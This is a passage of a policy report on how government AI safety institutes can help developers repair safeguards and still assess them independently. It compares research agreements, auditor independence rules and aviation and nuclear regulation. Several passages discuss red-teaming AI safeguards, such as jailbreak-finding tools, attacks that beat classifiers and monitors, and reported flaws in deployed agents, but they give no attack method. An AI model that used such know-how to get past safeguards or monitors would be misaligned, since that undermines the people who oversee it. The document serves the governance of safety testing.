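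The current rules are in section 3710a of title 15 of the US Code, as printed in govinfo's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), the laboratory can contribute staff, services, facilities, equipment and intellectual property, but not money. The company can contribute any of these, as well as money. The research must fit the laboratory's mission.

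The laboratory may use the company's money to hire people for the project, and these hires don't count against the agency's staffing limits. This would be an easy way for an institute as small as CAISI to grow, but a developer could then be paying the salaries of the people who attack its safeguards.

Ownership of an invention depends on who made it. The company keeps anything its employees invent alone, and normally gives the government a free licence to use it for government purposes. If a laboratory employee made or helped make the invention, the company can choose an exclusive licence for a field of use agreed in advance, and the laboratory can charge for it. The government keeps a permanent, free licence to use such an invention anywhere in the world, or to have others use it on its behalf. It can also make the company license the invention to someone else, but only in exceptional circumstances,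 such as a health or safety need that the company isn't meeting.

A laboratory may never disclose the trade secrets and confidential business information that a company brings to the project. The laboratory's director may withhold the results of the joint research for up to five years, even from freedom of information requests, if they would have counted as trade secrets had they come from the company. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend this period to 30 years for information, such as nuclear technology, that could take that long to commercialise.

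The law requires each agency to check that its standards of conduct cover the conflicts of interest CRADAs are likely to create, such as a former employee negotiating a licence with the agency. If an agency can't resolve a conflict under existing law, it must propose a legislative change to Congress. This section of the law mainly covers people with a personal stake in a deal. It has no rule for an agency that helps a company with a product and later has to judge that product.

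### What the public got from Taxol

Researchers working for the US government's cancer programme found paclitaxel, the compound in Taxol, in the bark of the Pacific yew tree. By 1989 two studies had shown that it helped against ovarian cancer. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, couldn't get enough of the drug, because producing a kilogram took roughly 5 to 14 tonnes of dried bark. Fewer than 500 patients had received it.

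NIH advertised for a company to develop paclitaxel, the cancer drug later sold as Taxol. Four applied, and Bristol-Myers Squibb scored far higher than the others. Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) that took effect in January 1991, NIH gave the company exclusive use of its trial data, and the company supplied NIH with free paclitaxel. The Food and Drug Administration approved Taxol in December 1992. NIH had run or funded five of the six studies in the company's application. Nearly 29,000 patients took part in NIH's trials over the life of the agreement, and by 2001 Taxol was the best-selling cancer drug in history.

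Senator Ron Wyden asked Congress's auditors, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to examine the deal. GAO's *Technology Transfer* (2003) gives the main figures.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| NIH's spending on trials that supported the agreement | $96 million |
| Company's payments towards those trials | $16 million |
| Free paclitaxel for NIH, at the prices some federal buyers paid | $92 million |
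| Royalties to NIH up to 2002 | $35 million |
| Company's own spending on development, by its account | Over $1 billion |
| Worldwide sales, 1993 to 2002 | $9 billion |
| Payments for Taxol by Medicare, the public health insurer for older people, 1994 to 1999 | $687 million |

Whether NIH did well financially depends on what one counts. The company's payments, the free drug and the royalties total $143 million, more than the $96 million NIH spent on the trials. NIH valued the drug at wholesale prices and put its total return above $200 million. But NIH spent $183 million on all its paclitaxel research up to 1997, and $484 million up to 2002. Those larger totals overstate the cost of developing Taxol, since they include studies in which patients received paclitaxel as standard treatment while researchers tested something else. The trials that used the free drug also produced data for the company,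 so the drug was only partly a payment to NIH.

NIH received a royalty of 0.5 per cent of worldwide sales. Its model agreement had suggested a ceiling of 5 to 8 per cent, and a 5 per cent royalty would have brought in about $350 million. With about $2 million from NIH, researchers at Florida State University had found a way to make paclitaxel from a more plentiful yew. The university licensed the patent to Bristol-Myers Squibb for a royalty that GAO estimated at 4.2 per cent. That royalty earned the university about $66 million in 2000 alone, nearly twice what NIH received in all the years to 2002.

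The university had something the company needed and couldn't get elsewhere. NIH's royalty covered three ways of giving the drug to patients, none of which the company used in its applications to the regulator, so half a per cent of sales may even have been generous. NIH's most valuable contribution was its trial data, which it had already given the company in 1991 in return for the drug. NIH couldn't patent the compound, paclitaxel, because scientists had published its structure and its effect on tumours years before.

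NIH also had few alternatives, since the second-ranked applicant had never developed a drug in the United States. GAO accepted that the partnership had benefited patients, but it questioned whether NIH had used its authority to get the best value for the government. Medicare's bill was partly a separate problem, because Medicare based its payments for cancer drugs on list prices that manufacturers reported. Even so, in late 2002 it paid 6.6 times what other federal programmes paid for Taxol, compared with an average of 3 times for other widely used cancer drugs.

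### The reasonable pricing clause

NIH tried to give the public some protection on price. In 1989, according to BioWorld, its director, James Wyngaarden, added a clause to its CRADAs calling for a "reasonable relationship" between a product's price, the public's investment in it and the public's health needs. NIH could require a company that wanted an exclusive licence to support its price with evidence.

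The Taxol agreement contained a weaker version, in which Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to take these factors into account but didn't have to present evidence. NIH chose to compare prices rather than analyze the company's costs in detail. It concluded that Taxol's price was reasonable, partly because it was below the median for recently approved cancer drugs and lower than in Canada. GAO said it couldn't evaluate the basis for that judgement.

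Companies saw the clause as price control, and many stopped working with NIH. An outside panel that reviewed the policy for NIH recommended dropping the clause as a standard feature (NIH, 1994), and NIH removed it in 1995. In the announcement, NIH director Harold Varmus said the clause had "driven industry away from potentially beneficial scientific collaborations" without benefiting the public enough to make up for it.

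NIH signed more agreements in the years that followed, which people often cite as proof that Varmus was right. Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), a non-profit that campaigns for cheaper medicines, disputes this. KEI (2023) separates standard CRADAs from materials CRADAs, a simpler kind in which a company mainly supplies a substance for NIH to study. KEI (2021) found that NIH signed more standard CRADAs per billion dollars of its budget while the clause was in force than it did afterwards. NIH's average budget in 2006 and 2007 was 3.1 times what it had been in the years of the clause, so even if the number of agreements had doubled, the number per dollar would have fallen by about a third.

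Neither side's figures settle the question. NIH's total budget is a rough measure of how much its own laboratories had to offer, because only those laboratories sign CRADAs and most of the budget goes to universities and other outside researchers. Counting agreements leaves out which companies stayed away and whether the ones that signed had the most promising drugs. If AISI made its free testing conditional on publishing general lessons, it would also risk losing partners, and it might not be able to tell afterwards whether the condition was the cause.

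### NIST's consortium agreement

NIST has used a CRADA to work with many AI organisations at once. In November 2023 it announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and ways of measuring AI systems. In May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, focused it more on innovation and adoption, and invited new members. Existing members had to sign an amendment to their agreements.

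Each consortium member signs its own CRADA with NIST and must name every employee who takes part, even informally. The consortium has six task groups, most of which work on tests, documentation and measurement. One group shares methods for measuring AI's relevance to chemical and biological security, and its work is the most similar to the institutes' work on safeguards.

The amended agreement also restricts what members may say in public about the consortium. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, they can use only a paragraph that NIST wrote, which includes a statement that NIST doesn't evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any. NIST asks members to send it drafts of opinion articles for clearance. These rules stop a company from advertising its membership as a government endorsement. They also make it harder for a university or non-profit inside the consortium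 to criticise how NIST runs it.

### The legal form of CAISI's agreements

CAISI tests individual developers' models separately from the consortium, under agreements the public knows less about. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), and they apparently still are after CAISI renegotiated them. A spokesperson said the partnerships "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

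The legal form of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI is not public. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* calls them only "agreements". They allow testing in classified environments. Such work usually requires binding secrecy commitments, so there may be further unannounced contracts with any of the five companies.

CAISI announces at least some of its CRADAs. In March 2026 it signed one with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for analysing data without exposing it, and NIST's *Announcement* (2026) uses the term in its headline. The developer agreements are therefore probably not CRADAs, though this is only an inference.

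In September 2026, CBS News reported that the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August without releasing it (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Outsiders can't tell whether the framework changed the terms on which CAISI works with developers.

### What a CRADA would settle for safeguard testing

A CRADA would set defaults for some questions that a memorandum can leave vague, such as who owns a new testing method. Suppose that, while testing an OpenAI model under a CRADA, CAISI's staff invent a program that finds universal jailbreaks. If the program is patentable, OpenAI could choose an exclusive licence for the agreed field of use. CAISI would still be able to use the program on Anthropic's models, because the government keeps its own licence. But Anthropic couldn't use it to test its own models, and neither could an independent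 group such as FAR.AI unless it was working for the government.

The extent of OpenAI's rights would depend on how the agreement defined the field of use. If the field were "testing the safeguards of language models", OpenAI would control nearly every private use of a tool that public employees had helped to invent. A narrower field, such as OpenAI's own products, would let CAISI license the tool to everyone else. A consortium agreement could also divide the rights among several companies, since the law requires a laboratory with several partners to offer them licences that together cover the same rights as one exclusive licence.

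Most jailbreaks probably aren't worth patenting, so the secrecy rules would apply more often than the patent rules. CAISI found the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, and OpenAI described them that September. Under a CRADA, CAISI might have been able to withhold its own findings until 2030, if they were the kind of information a company could treat as a trade secret. A five-year delay may suit a new drug, but AI developers replace their models within months, so the findings would be useless to other firms by the time they came out. Five years is the legal maximum, though, and the partners could agree on a much shorter period.

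CAISI could never pass on trade secrets that a developer brought to the work. If it learned from OpenAI's internal documents how a monitor reached its verdicts, it couldn't share those documents with Anthropic. It could describe a type of attack that works on many monitors, as long as the description didn't reveal OpenAI's design. The difficult cases would involve what testers remember, since they would still know how one company's classifier worked when they attacked the next company's, whatever the contract required.

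A CRADA would do less to give taxpayers a financial return, because royalties come from licensed inventions. A developer gains most from learning about a weakness before criminals do, and it can fix the weakness without licensing anything, much as Bristol-Myers Squibb used NIH's trial data without paying a royalty on it. The law allows CAISI to ask a developer to pay towards the testing, but that would bring back the problem of testers who depend on the firm's money.

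### What a CRADA would leave open

The Food and Drug Administration, a separate agency from NIH, decided whether Taxol was safe and effective enough to sell. But NIH itself judged its partner's pricing while relying on that partner for the drug its patients were taking. NIH's conclusion may have been correct, but someone else should have made that kind of judgement.

CAISI has no separate regulator to give its evidence to. It helps developers strengthen their safeguards and then assesses the same developers' next models. Section 3710a does not require different staff to do the two jobs or a waiting period between them. CAISI and a developer could write such terms into a CRADA, and could also agree that the developer has no say over published assessments. But outsiders would have to see the agreement to be reassured by it, and the law only requires an agency to keep a record of its CRADAs.

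Royalties could create a new conflict of interest. Ten NIH inventors shared $7.7 million of the Taxol royalties under rules meant to reward government scientists for useful work. If CAISI staff helped invent a classifier and received a share of its royalties, they would profit from its sales. They shouldn't assess it afterwards, but CAISI is small, and they might be the people best able to find its flaws.

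A CRADA also wouldn't protect CAISI from political pressure, such as the request for informal reports to the White House that ABC News described. The law requires an agency head who rejects a CRADA proposed by a government-run laboratory to give the laboratory's director a written explanation, but it doesn't require one from an official who tells the laboratory not to publish a finding.

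## What auditor independence rules imply for AI institutes

American law on cooperative research doesn't stop a federal laboratory from helping a company with a product and later judging that product. American law on auditing is stricter. Since 2002 it has barred auditors, who check a company's accounts for the benefit of its investors, from selling certain services to the companies they audit, mainly because the auditors would end up checking their own work.

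### Consulting fees and the fall of Arthur Andersen

Companies listed on American exchanges must have an outside accounting firm audit their accounts every year. The company pays the auditor, so the auditor has a reason to keep it happy. That reason grew stronger as the big accounting firms moved into consulting. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, estimated in 2000 that consulting and similar work brought in about half the revenue of the five largest firms, up from 13 per cent in 1981. An audit partner who challenged a client's accounts now risked losing a much larger contract, such as one for a new computer system.

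SEC rules that took effect in February 2001 limited some of these services and required most public companies to disclose information about the other work their auditors did for them. Ten months later Enron, an energy trader, went bankrupt. It had used partnerships, some of them run by its own finance chief, to hide debts and inflate profits. In 2000 its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for the company. An investigation by members of Enron's board found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships, so its auditors were approving the accounts of deals their own firm had advised on.

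Andersen staff shredded Enron papers, and in June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

Consulting may not have caused the failure, since a $25 million audit fee alone is a strong reason to please a client. But Congress wanted to remove the conflict and passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002.

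### What auditors may not sell

Section 201 of the act bars auditors from selling eight types of services to the companies they audit, and lets the board that oversees auditors add others. Most of the eight are roughly similar to work an AI institute might do for a developer.

| Barred service | What an institute might do instead |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | Keep the developer's records of safety tests |
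| Designing or installing financial information systems | Help to build a classifier |
| Valuations and fairness opinions | Estimate the risk figures in the developer's safety case |
| Actuarial work | Estimate how many people would attempt misuse |
| Internal audit | Serve as the developer's regular red team |
| Management or recruitment | Decide which users to ban, or help to choose the head of safety |
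| Broking, investment advice or investment banking | Help the developer to find investors |
| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | Argue the developer's case to a regulator |

Auditors can still sell other services, including most tax advice, if the client's audit committee, a group of its directors, approves them in advance.

The SEC implements the ban through Rule 2-01 of its *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*. An auditor fails the rule's general test if a "reasonable investor" who knew all the facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially, so even an honest auditor can fail. The SEC first considers whether a service or relationship gives the auditor and the client a mutual or conflicting interest, has the auditor check its own work, or makes the auditor a manager, employee, or advocate of the client.

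Several of the bans, including those on keeping a client's books, designing its systems and valuing its assets, don't apply if it is reasonable to conclude that the results won't be examined in the audit. The ban on management functions has no such exception, and it covers any "ongoing monitoring function" for the client. The rules also treat an accounting firm as a single unit, so a firm can't satisfy them by putting its consultants and its auditors in different departments.

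The European Union adopted a similar list in *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014), which covers listed companies, banks and insurers. An auditor that designs a client's internal financial controls may not audit the client in that year or the next one. The EU also limits the fees for services it allows. Tysiac's *European audit reform proposal moving forward*, written while the law was still a draft, described a cap of 70 per cent of the audit fees. The final law uses the average audit fee over three years, so an auditor that earned an average of €1 million a year from auditing a client could sell that client up to €700,000 of other work.

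These laws still let accounting firms consult for companies they don't audit. According to the European Commission's *Closing keynote speech* (2025), firms that audit Europe's most important companies earn an average of 67 per cent of their revenue from non-audit work.

### The rules in 2026

The American ban is still in force. The SEC can't repeal the list in section 201, because Congress wrote it into law, but it is reviewing the rules around it. SEC staff will update their published answers to auditors' questions, work with the audit oversight board on the board's independence rules, and then perhaps revise Rule 2-01, with no proposal before 2027 (Center for Audit Quality, *Conversation with SEC Leaders*, 2026). Kurt Hohl, the SEC's chief accountant, denied that the aim was to weaken the rules (Ho, *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, 2026).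 He cited private equity's investments in accounting firms and the spread of AI as reasons for the review.

A separate SEC proposal would weaken another reform of 2002. About 1,700 companies would no longer need an auditor's opinion on their internal financial controls, according to *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026). The European Commission consulted on the supervision of auditors in April 2026 (Forvis Mazars, *How could changes in audit supervision impact the audit committee*, 2026). Britain's audit regulator warned firms in November against exaggerating their use of AI to sell clients extra services (Hodge, *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights*, 2026).

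Auditors do break independence rules. *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022), from the Texas accountants' society TXCPA, notes that regulators have found each of the four largest firms selling forbidden services to audit clients. It therefore objected when the SEC eased parts of Rule 2-01 in 2020. *SEC Settlement with Audit Firm Serves as Reminder of Important Independence Rules* (Stanley and Yenter, 2024) describes a case over such services that the SEC settled in 2024 with a much smaller firm, the former auditor of the electric-truck maker Lordstown Motors.

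### Whether the ban was needed

Companies began disclosing their auditors' fees in 2001, which let researchers check whether auditors who earned more from nonaudit work had been more lenient. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The Relation between Auditors' Fees for Nonaudit Services and Earnings Management*, collected the fees from companies' filings and looked for signs that managers had manipulated reported profits.

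One sign was profits that just met or slightly beat analysts' forecasts. Another was large discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that hasn't yet arrived or left as cash, such as unpaid invoices or an allowance for bad debts, and managers have some freedom in estimating them. Researchers use a model to predict a company's accruals from factors such as sales growth, and call the difference between reported and predicted accruals discretionary. If a company reports accruals of $5 million and the model predicts $3 million, the discretionary part is $2 million.

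Companies with higher non-audit fees were more likely to show both signs, while those with higher audit fees were less likely to. Share prices also fell slightly on the day a company disclosed unexpectedly high non-audit fees. But *The Relation Between Auditor's Fees for Non-Audit Services and Earnings Quality* (Johnson, Nelson and Frankel, 2002), an earlier version of the study, found no link between these fees and other profit targets.

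Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis on much the same data but adjusted for performance, because unusually profitable or unprofitable companies tend to have unusual accruals for innocent reasons. Most of the effect disappeared, and fees remained linked only to accruals that lowered profits. This is poor evidence of leniency, since a lenient auditor would be expected to let a client raise its profits. The researchers also found no reliable link between fees and share prices, or between fees and meeting analysts' forecasts.

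An auditor that doubts a company will survive another year has to include a warning in its report, which managers dislike because it can scare off lenders. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied more than 1,100 companies in financial distress and found that auditors with higher non-audit fees did not give fewer of these warnings. They suggested that auditors had more to lose from lawsuits and a damaged reputation than from angering a client.

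Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) came closest to testing the ban, because the large accounting firms gave them data on fees by type of service. They compared companies that had corrected their published accounts between 1995 and 2000 with similar companies that hadn't. Fees for designing financial systems and for internal audit, two services Congress later banned, had no significant link with corrections. Fees for unspecified services had some link. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had fewer corrections, perhaps because the auditors learned something useful about the client from the tax work.

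Together, the studies give weak support for the ban. They can't rule out harm, because companies that buy a lot of consulting differ from others in ways that researchers can't fully measure, and an average over thousands of companies could hide a few disasters like Enron. The ban was also meant to reassure investors, and it placed only a modest burden on companies because they could buy consulting from another firm. An AI developer would find it much harder to replace a government team that knows which questions about nuclear weapons are dangerous.

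### Five threats to an institute's judgement

The international ethics code for accountants divides threats to an auditor's judgement into self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation. Suppose AISI breaks a developer's classifier in March and suggests a repair, then in September publishes a report on the developer's next model, which uses the repaired classifier.

A self-interest threat arises when an auditor stands to gain from a favourable result, for instance because it owns shares in the client. AISI takes no fee, but it has to show ministers that its work makes products safer, and the repaired classifier is one of its successes. Individual testers may also hope to work for the developer.

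The threat of self-review is much more direct here. If the September team finds that the repair failed, it has to report that its own advice was bad, or at least incomplete. The accountants' code bars auditors of listed companies from providing any service that might create this threat.

The advocacy threat is the risk that an auditor will promote its client's position to others. AISI itself has little reason to promote a developer's position, though ministers who want that developer to invest in Britain have reason to. The danger is greater at CAISI, because NIST says the work of CAISI's scientists includes protecting American AI innovations.

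Familiarity grows out of long or close contact, such as the daily conversations between the institutes and Anthropic during critical phases of testing. Rule 2-01 addresses this partly by restricting moves between auditors and their clients. Someone who leaves a client to join its auditor may not take part in an audit covering any period when they worked for the client. If a member of an audit team takes a senior financial job at the client before a year has passed, the audit firm generally loses its independence.

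AISI could adopt the first of these rules fairly easily. A researcher who came from OpenAI would not assess models that OpenAI developed while she worked there. Because developers replace their models often, the restriction might last only a year or so. A one-year ban on moving to a developer would have a bigger drawback, since it could discourage the specialists AISI most needs from joining.

Intimidation usually means a client threatens to replace its auditor. A developer can similarly threaten to withdraw an institute's access, and the White House's 2026 request showed that a foreign government can also take that access away.

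### Reporting, advising and building

Which of these threats matter depends on what the institute did in March. Auditors who discover that one clerk can both approve and pay invoices have to tell the client, and this isn't considered consulting. Similarly, AISI can report that an attack got through and remain independent. If the developer chooses its own repair, AISI is evaluating the developer's work in its September report.

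Advising on the repair is harder to classify. An auditor may recommend that one person approve invoices and another pay them, as long as the client's managers decide what to do. But advice can be so detailed that the managers' decision is a formality. AISI explains why an attack worked when it tells a developer that its output classifier can't see the user's question. But if it also recommends a particular design, a threshold and a set of training examples, and the developer adopts all of them, AISI has done most of the work of designing the safeguard.

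A sensible test is whether finding that the safeguard failed would mean criticizing AISI's own recommendation. If so, other people should write the public assessment, and AISI should disclose what it advised. It would help if testers recorded their advice as they gave it, because six months later neither side may remember who suggested what.

Auditor independence rules would clearly bar an institute from testing a safeguard it helped build. The National Nuclear Security Administration supplied the warning signs for Anthropic's nuclear classifier and then checked the results, which an auditor could not do with a client's accounting system. The exception in Rule 2-01 suggests that the agency could keep helping to build such classifiers if someone else assessed them, perhaps specialists from a weapons laboratory that took no part in the project.

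### Where the comparison breaks down

Institutes don't sell their help, so they have no consulting income to protect, and the European fee cap has no obvious equivalent. One could apply the 70 per cent ratio to staff time, so that an institute that spent 420 working days helping a developer would have to spend at least 600 assessing it. But this would encourage institutes to pad their assessments, and the same people could still do both jobs.

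Institutes also issue no formal opinion. An auditor signs a statement on whether the accounts are fair, and investors who rely on it may sue if the auditor was careless. Without such a statement, a mistaken report from AISI misleads people less directly. This weakens the case for strict rules, but it also removes some of the discipline that DeFond and colleagues thought had kept auditors honest. An institute that overlooks a flaw probably won't be sued, though its reputation would suffer.

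The best argument against copying the auditors' rules is that strict separation would make assessors less well informed, even though it would also make them less biased. AISI's inside access to GPT-5's safeguards probably helped it find an attack that every other group missed, and much of what a tester learns from repairing one version is useful for attacking the next. The finding about tax services hints that auditors benefit in the same way.

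Separation is also harder when there are few qualified people. Even in auditing, one company's chair complained to Hohl that independence restrictions left it with no choice of auditor. *A decade of EU audit reform*, from the European capital markets research institute ECMI, reports that the number of auditors and firms has fallen and that a few big firms still dominate the market. Only some of AISI's technical staff can attack a safeguard well. A rule that disqualified the whole institute, as the SEC would disqualify a whole accounting firm, might leave nobody in the British government able to do the assessment.

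### Why self-review survives without fees

The objection to reviewing one's own work applies even when the reviewer is honest and has no money at stake. Cook (1950), then an SEC commissioner, told accountants that independence rules existed mainly to guard against bias they didn't recognise in themselves. He thought outright liars were a simpler problem because the law could already deal with them.

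Even an unbiased team has blind spots. Suppose a classifier has ten serious weaknesses, and AISI's testers, with their particular skills and habits, find six. The developer fixes those six. When the same testers search again in the same way, they find nothing and honestly report that they found no serious weaknesses, although four remain. A different team with a 60 per cent chance of finding each weakness could expect to find two or three of them.

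| Who tests the repaired classifier | Weaknesses remaining | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|
| The same team, searching the same way | 4 | 0 |
| A different team, with a 60 per cent chance of finding each | 4 | 2.4 on average |

Real testers learn new methods between visits, so the same team would probably do better than zero. The gap is still a good reason to change testers, even when nobody doubts their honesty.

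An institute could do this without losing much knowledge. The new team would first attack the safeguard without reading its predecessors' notes, so that it didn't simply repeat their search. It would then read the notes and try again. This costs more than a single round of testing, so small institutes might reserve it for the models they consider most dangerous.

### Outside auditors for six companies

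Developers will soon have auditors of their own. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Microsoft, which has testing agreements with both institutes, did not sign.

The White House announced the dates on 3 December. By the end of the month, each company is to form an internal safety team, announce a timetable for technical controls, and "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety", as quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says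 AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

The order of the deadlines could create a self-review threat. An auditor hired on 31 December will arrive a month before the standards are due, and the company may ask it to help write them. By the SEC's principles, an auditor that drafted a company's controls shouldn't then judge whether they are good enough. The word "monitor" is also awkward, because Rule 2-01 bars a financial auditor from taking on ongoing monitoring for its client. The SEC's rule doesn't apply to audits of model safety, but a company could follow it anyway by hiring one firm to monitor its models day to day and another to report on them.

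Each company will also presumably choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please the company it audits. Sarbanes-Oxley addressed this long-standing problem by making independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring and supervising the auditor. The board committees in the accord could do the same if the companies set them up in time.

Private auditors could reduce the institutes' conflict of interest. If a company's auditor reported on its safeguards, AISI and CAISI would be freer to help repair them. Alternatively, the institutes could check the auditors, much as the American audit oversight board inspects accounting firms by re-examining some of their audits. An institute would attack a sample of the safeguards that private auditors had approved, excluding any it had helped repair, and publish how often its attacks succeeded. CAISI could check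 only a few because its budget is small.

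## Joint safety research in aviation and nuclear power

For decades, regulators in aviation and nuclear power have done safety research with the companies they oversee, whereas American law bars auditors from working on the accounts they check. Each industry has also had a regulator that got too close to the companies it oversaw, and these failures make it easier to see what has kept joint work from weakening oversight.

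### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team

Two airline crashes in the United States killed 340 people in 1996. The next year a White House commission set a goal of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent in ten years. To meet it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) with companies and unions. A CAST overview lists Boeing, Airbus, the engine maker GE, pilots' unions and airline associations as members. *Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST)* also lists NASA, the US Defense Department and Canada's transport ministry.

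CAST began with the kinds of accident that killed the most people, such as crews flying a sound aircraft into a hillside they couldn't see. Groups from government, companies and unions studied investigators' reports on past accidents, identified what had gone wrong and proposed fixes. They estimated how many of the accidents each fix would have prevented and what it would cost. If one fix would have prevented 12 of 20 accidents for $100 million and another would have prevented 5 for $5 million, the second would be the better place to start, though the team might adopt both.

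Members carry out the fixes voluntarily, and CAST then checks whether they work. But the FAA can also make a fix compulsory. In 2000 it required most airliners to carry one of the first fixes, equipment that warns crews when they are approaching high ground. An airline that ignored CAST's advice knew that a rule might follow.

The FAA (2016) reported that the fatality risk in American commercial aviation fell by 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008. It credited the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) along with new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and didn't estimate how much each contributed. Comparing the United States with countries that had no such team wouldn't isolate the team's effect, because airlines in those countries fly the same aircraft and benefit from many of the same fixes.

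The goal was also about the rate of fatal accidents, while the result is for fatality risk, which depends on both that rate and the share of people on board who die. Suppose a country has ten crashes in one decade that each kill everyone on board, and five in the next that each kill a fifth. If the number of flights stays the same, the fatal accident rate halves but the fatality risk falls by 90 per cent.

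Hardly anyone died on American airlines in 1998, so the 83 per cent fall can't be a simple comparison of 1998 with 2008. It must depend on averages over several years or on estimates of risk. If the averages included 1996, an unusually bad year, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway, because better years usually follow bad ones. CAST probably deserves part of the credit, but nobody can tell how much from the published figure.

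### Pooled flight data

As crashes became rarer, CAST had fewer of them to learn from. In October 2007 the FAA and the industry launched Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) to look for warning signs in ordinary flights. It combines FAA data with airlines' private safety data and information from manufacturers and public sources. The airlines' data include flight recordings and crews' voluntary reports of their own mistakes.

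Pooling flight data makes rare problems visible. Suppose the approach to one type of runway goes wrong once in 100,000 flights. An airline that makes 50,000 such flights a year would see the problem about once every two years, and might dismiss it as bad luck. Pooled data from 10 million such flights a year would include about 100 cases, enough to look for a common cause.

According to the FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety*, the participants include 46 scheduled airlines and 63 corporate and business operators, and the pool covers 99 per cent of US airlines' commercial operations. CAST has adopted more than 100 fixes since it began, and it drew on this data for the latest 22.

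Airlines would be unlikely to share records of their mistakes if the regulator could use them to impose fines. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government, therefore holds the airlines' data and removes identifying details. Business Aviation Insider describes it as a trusted third party for operators worried about privacy. The FAA pays for the programme, and its rules limit the information to safety purposes and bar its use for punishment, according to *Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS)*. A federal regulation also prevents the FAA from using an airline's flight recordings in enforcement, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA can still act if an inspector finds the same fault by ordinary means.

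These protections mean that passengers can't use the pool to compare airlines. The data also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, later found that records collected before the collision included more than 15,000 occasions since October 2021 when helicopters and airliners had come close to each other near the airport.

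### Boeing employees acting for the regulator

The FAA works with companies in a much riskier way when it certifies new aircraft. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a design, so the law allows it to authorise some of a manufacturer's employees to do checks on its behalf. The manufacturer still pays them and decides on their promotions.

In March 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, the twelfth version of an aircraft Boeing introduced in the 1960s. Boeing had added software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False sensor readings set off the software on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

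After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's faulty technical assumptions, its managers' lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The committee concluded that the delegation system creates "inherent conflicts of interest", according to AirInsight. It had found several cases in which Boeing's authorised employees failed to give the FAA important information. Sometimes an employee raised a concern, but only inside Boeing.

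The investigators' main account, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's authorised employees knew about the test, but no one told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who answered reported undue pressure.

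Boeing and the FAA were both members of CAST throughout this period. Boeing was one company among many there, and its staff weren't approving Boeing aircraft on the government's behalf. CAST wasn't designed to catch this kind of failure. It measured deaths on American airlines, and both 737 MAX crashes happened abroad.

Only Democratic staff wrote the report, but members of both parties backed a reform bill that September, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020). In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and it bars managers from pressuring or interfering with them. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

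Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, because replacing that system would have required many more government engineers. The FAA stopped letting Boeing sign off on individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and returned part of that job to the company in September 2025.

Evaluators can depend on AI developers' employees in a similar way, although none of these employees approve models for a government. When METR assessed Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, it relied partly on benchmark scores from Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff had left out an unfavorable result, METR would have had little chance of noticing.

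### Why the United States split its nuclear agency

In 1954 Congress made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting and regulating civilian nuclear power. By the early 1970s some of its own researchers doubted that reactors' emergency cooling systems would work as its rules assumed. Critics argued that an agency trying to get reactors built would be slow to admit that they had a serious safety problem.

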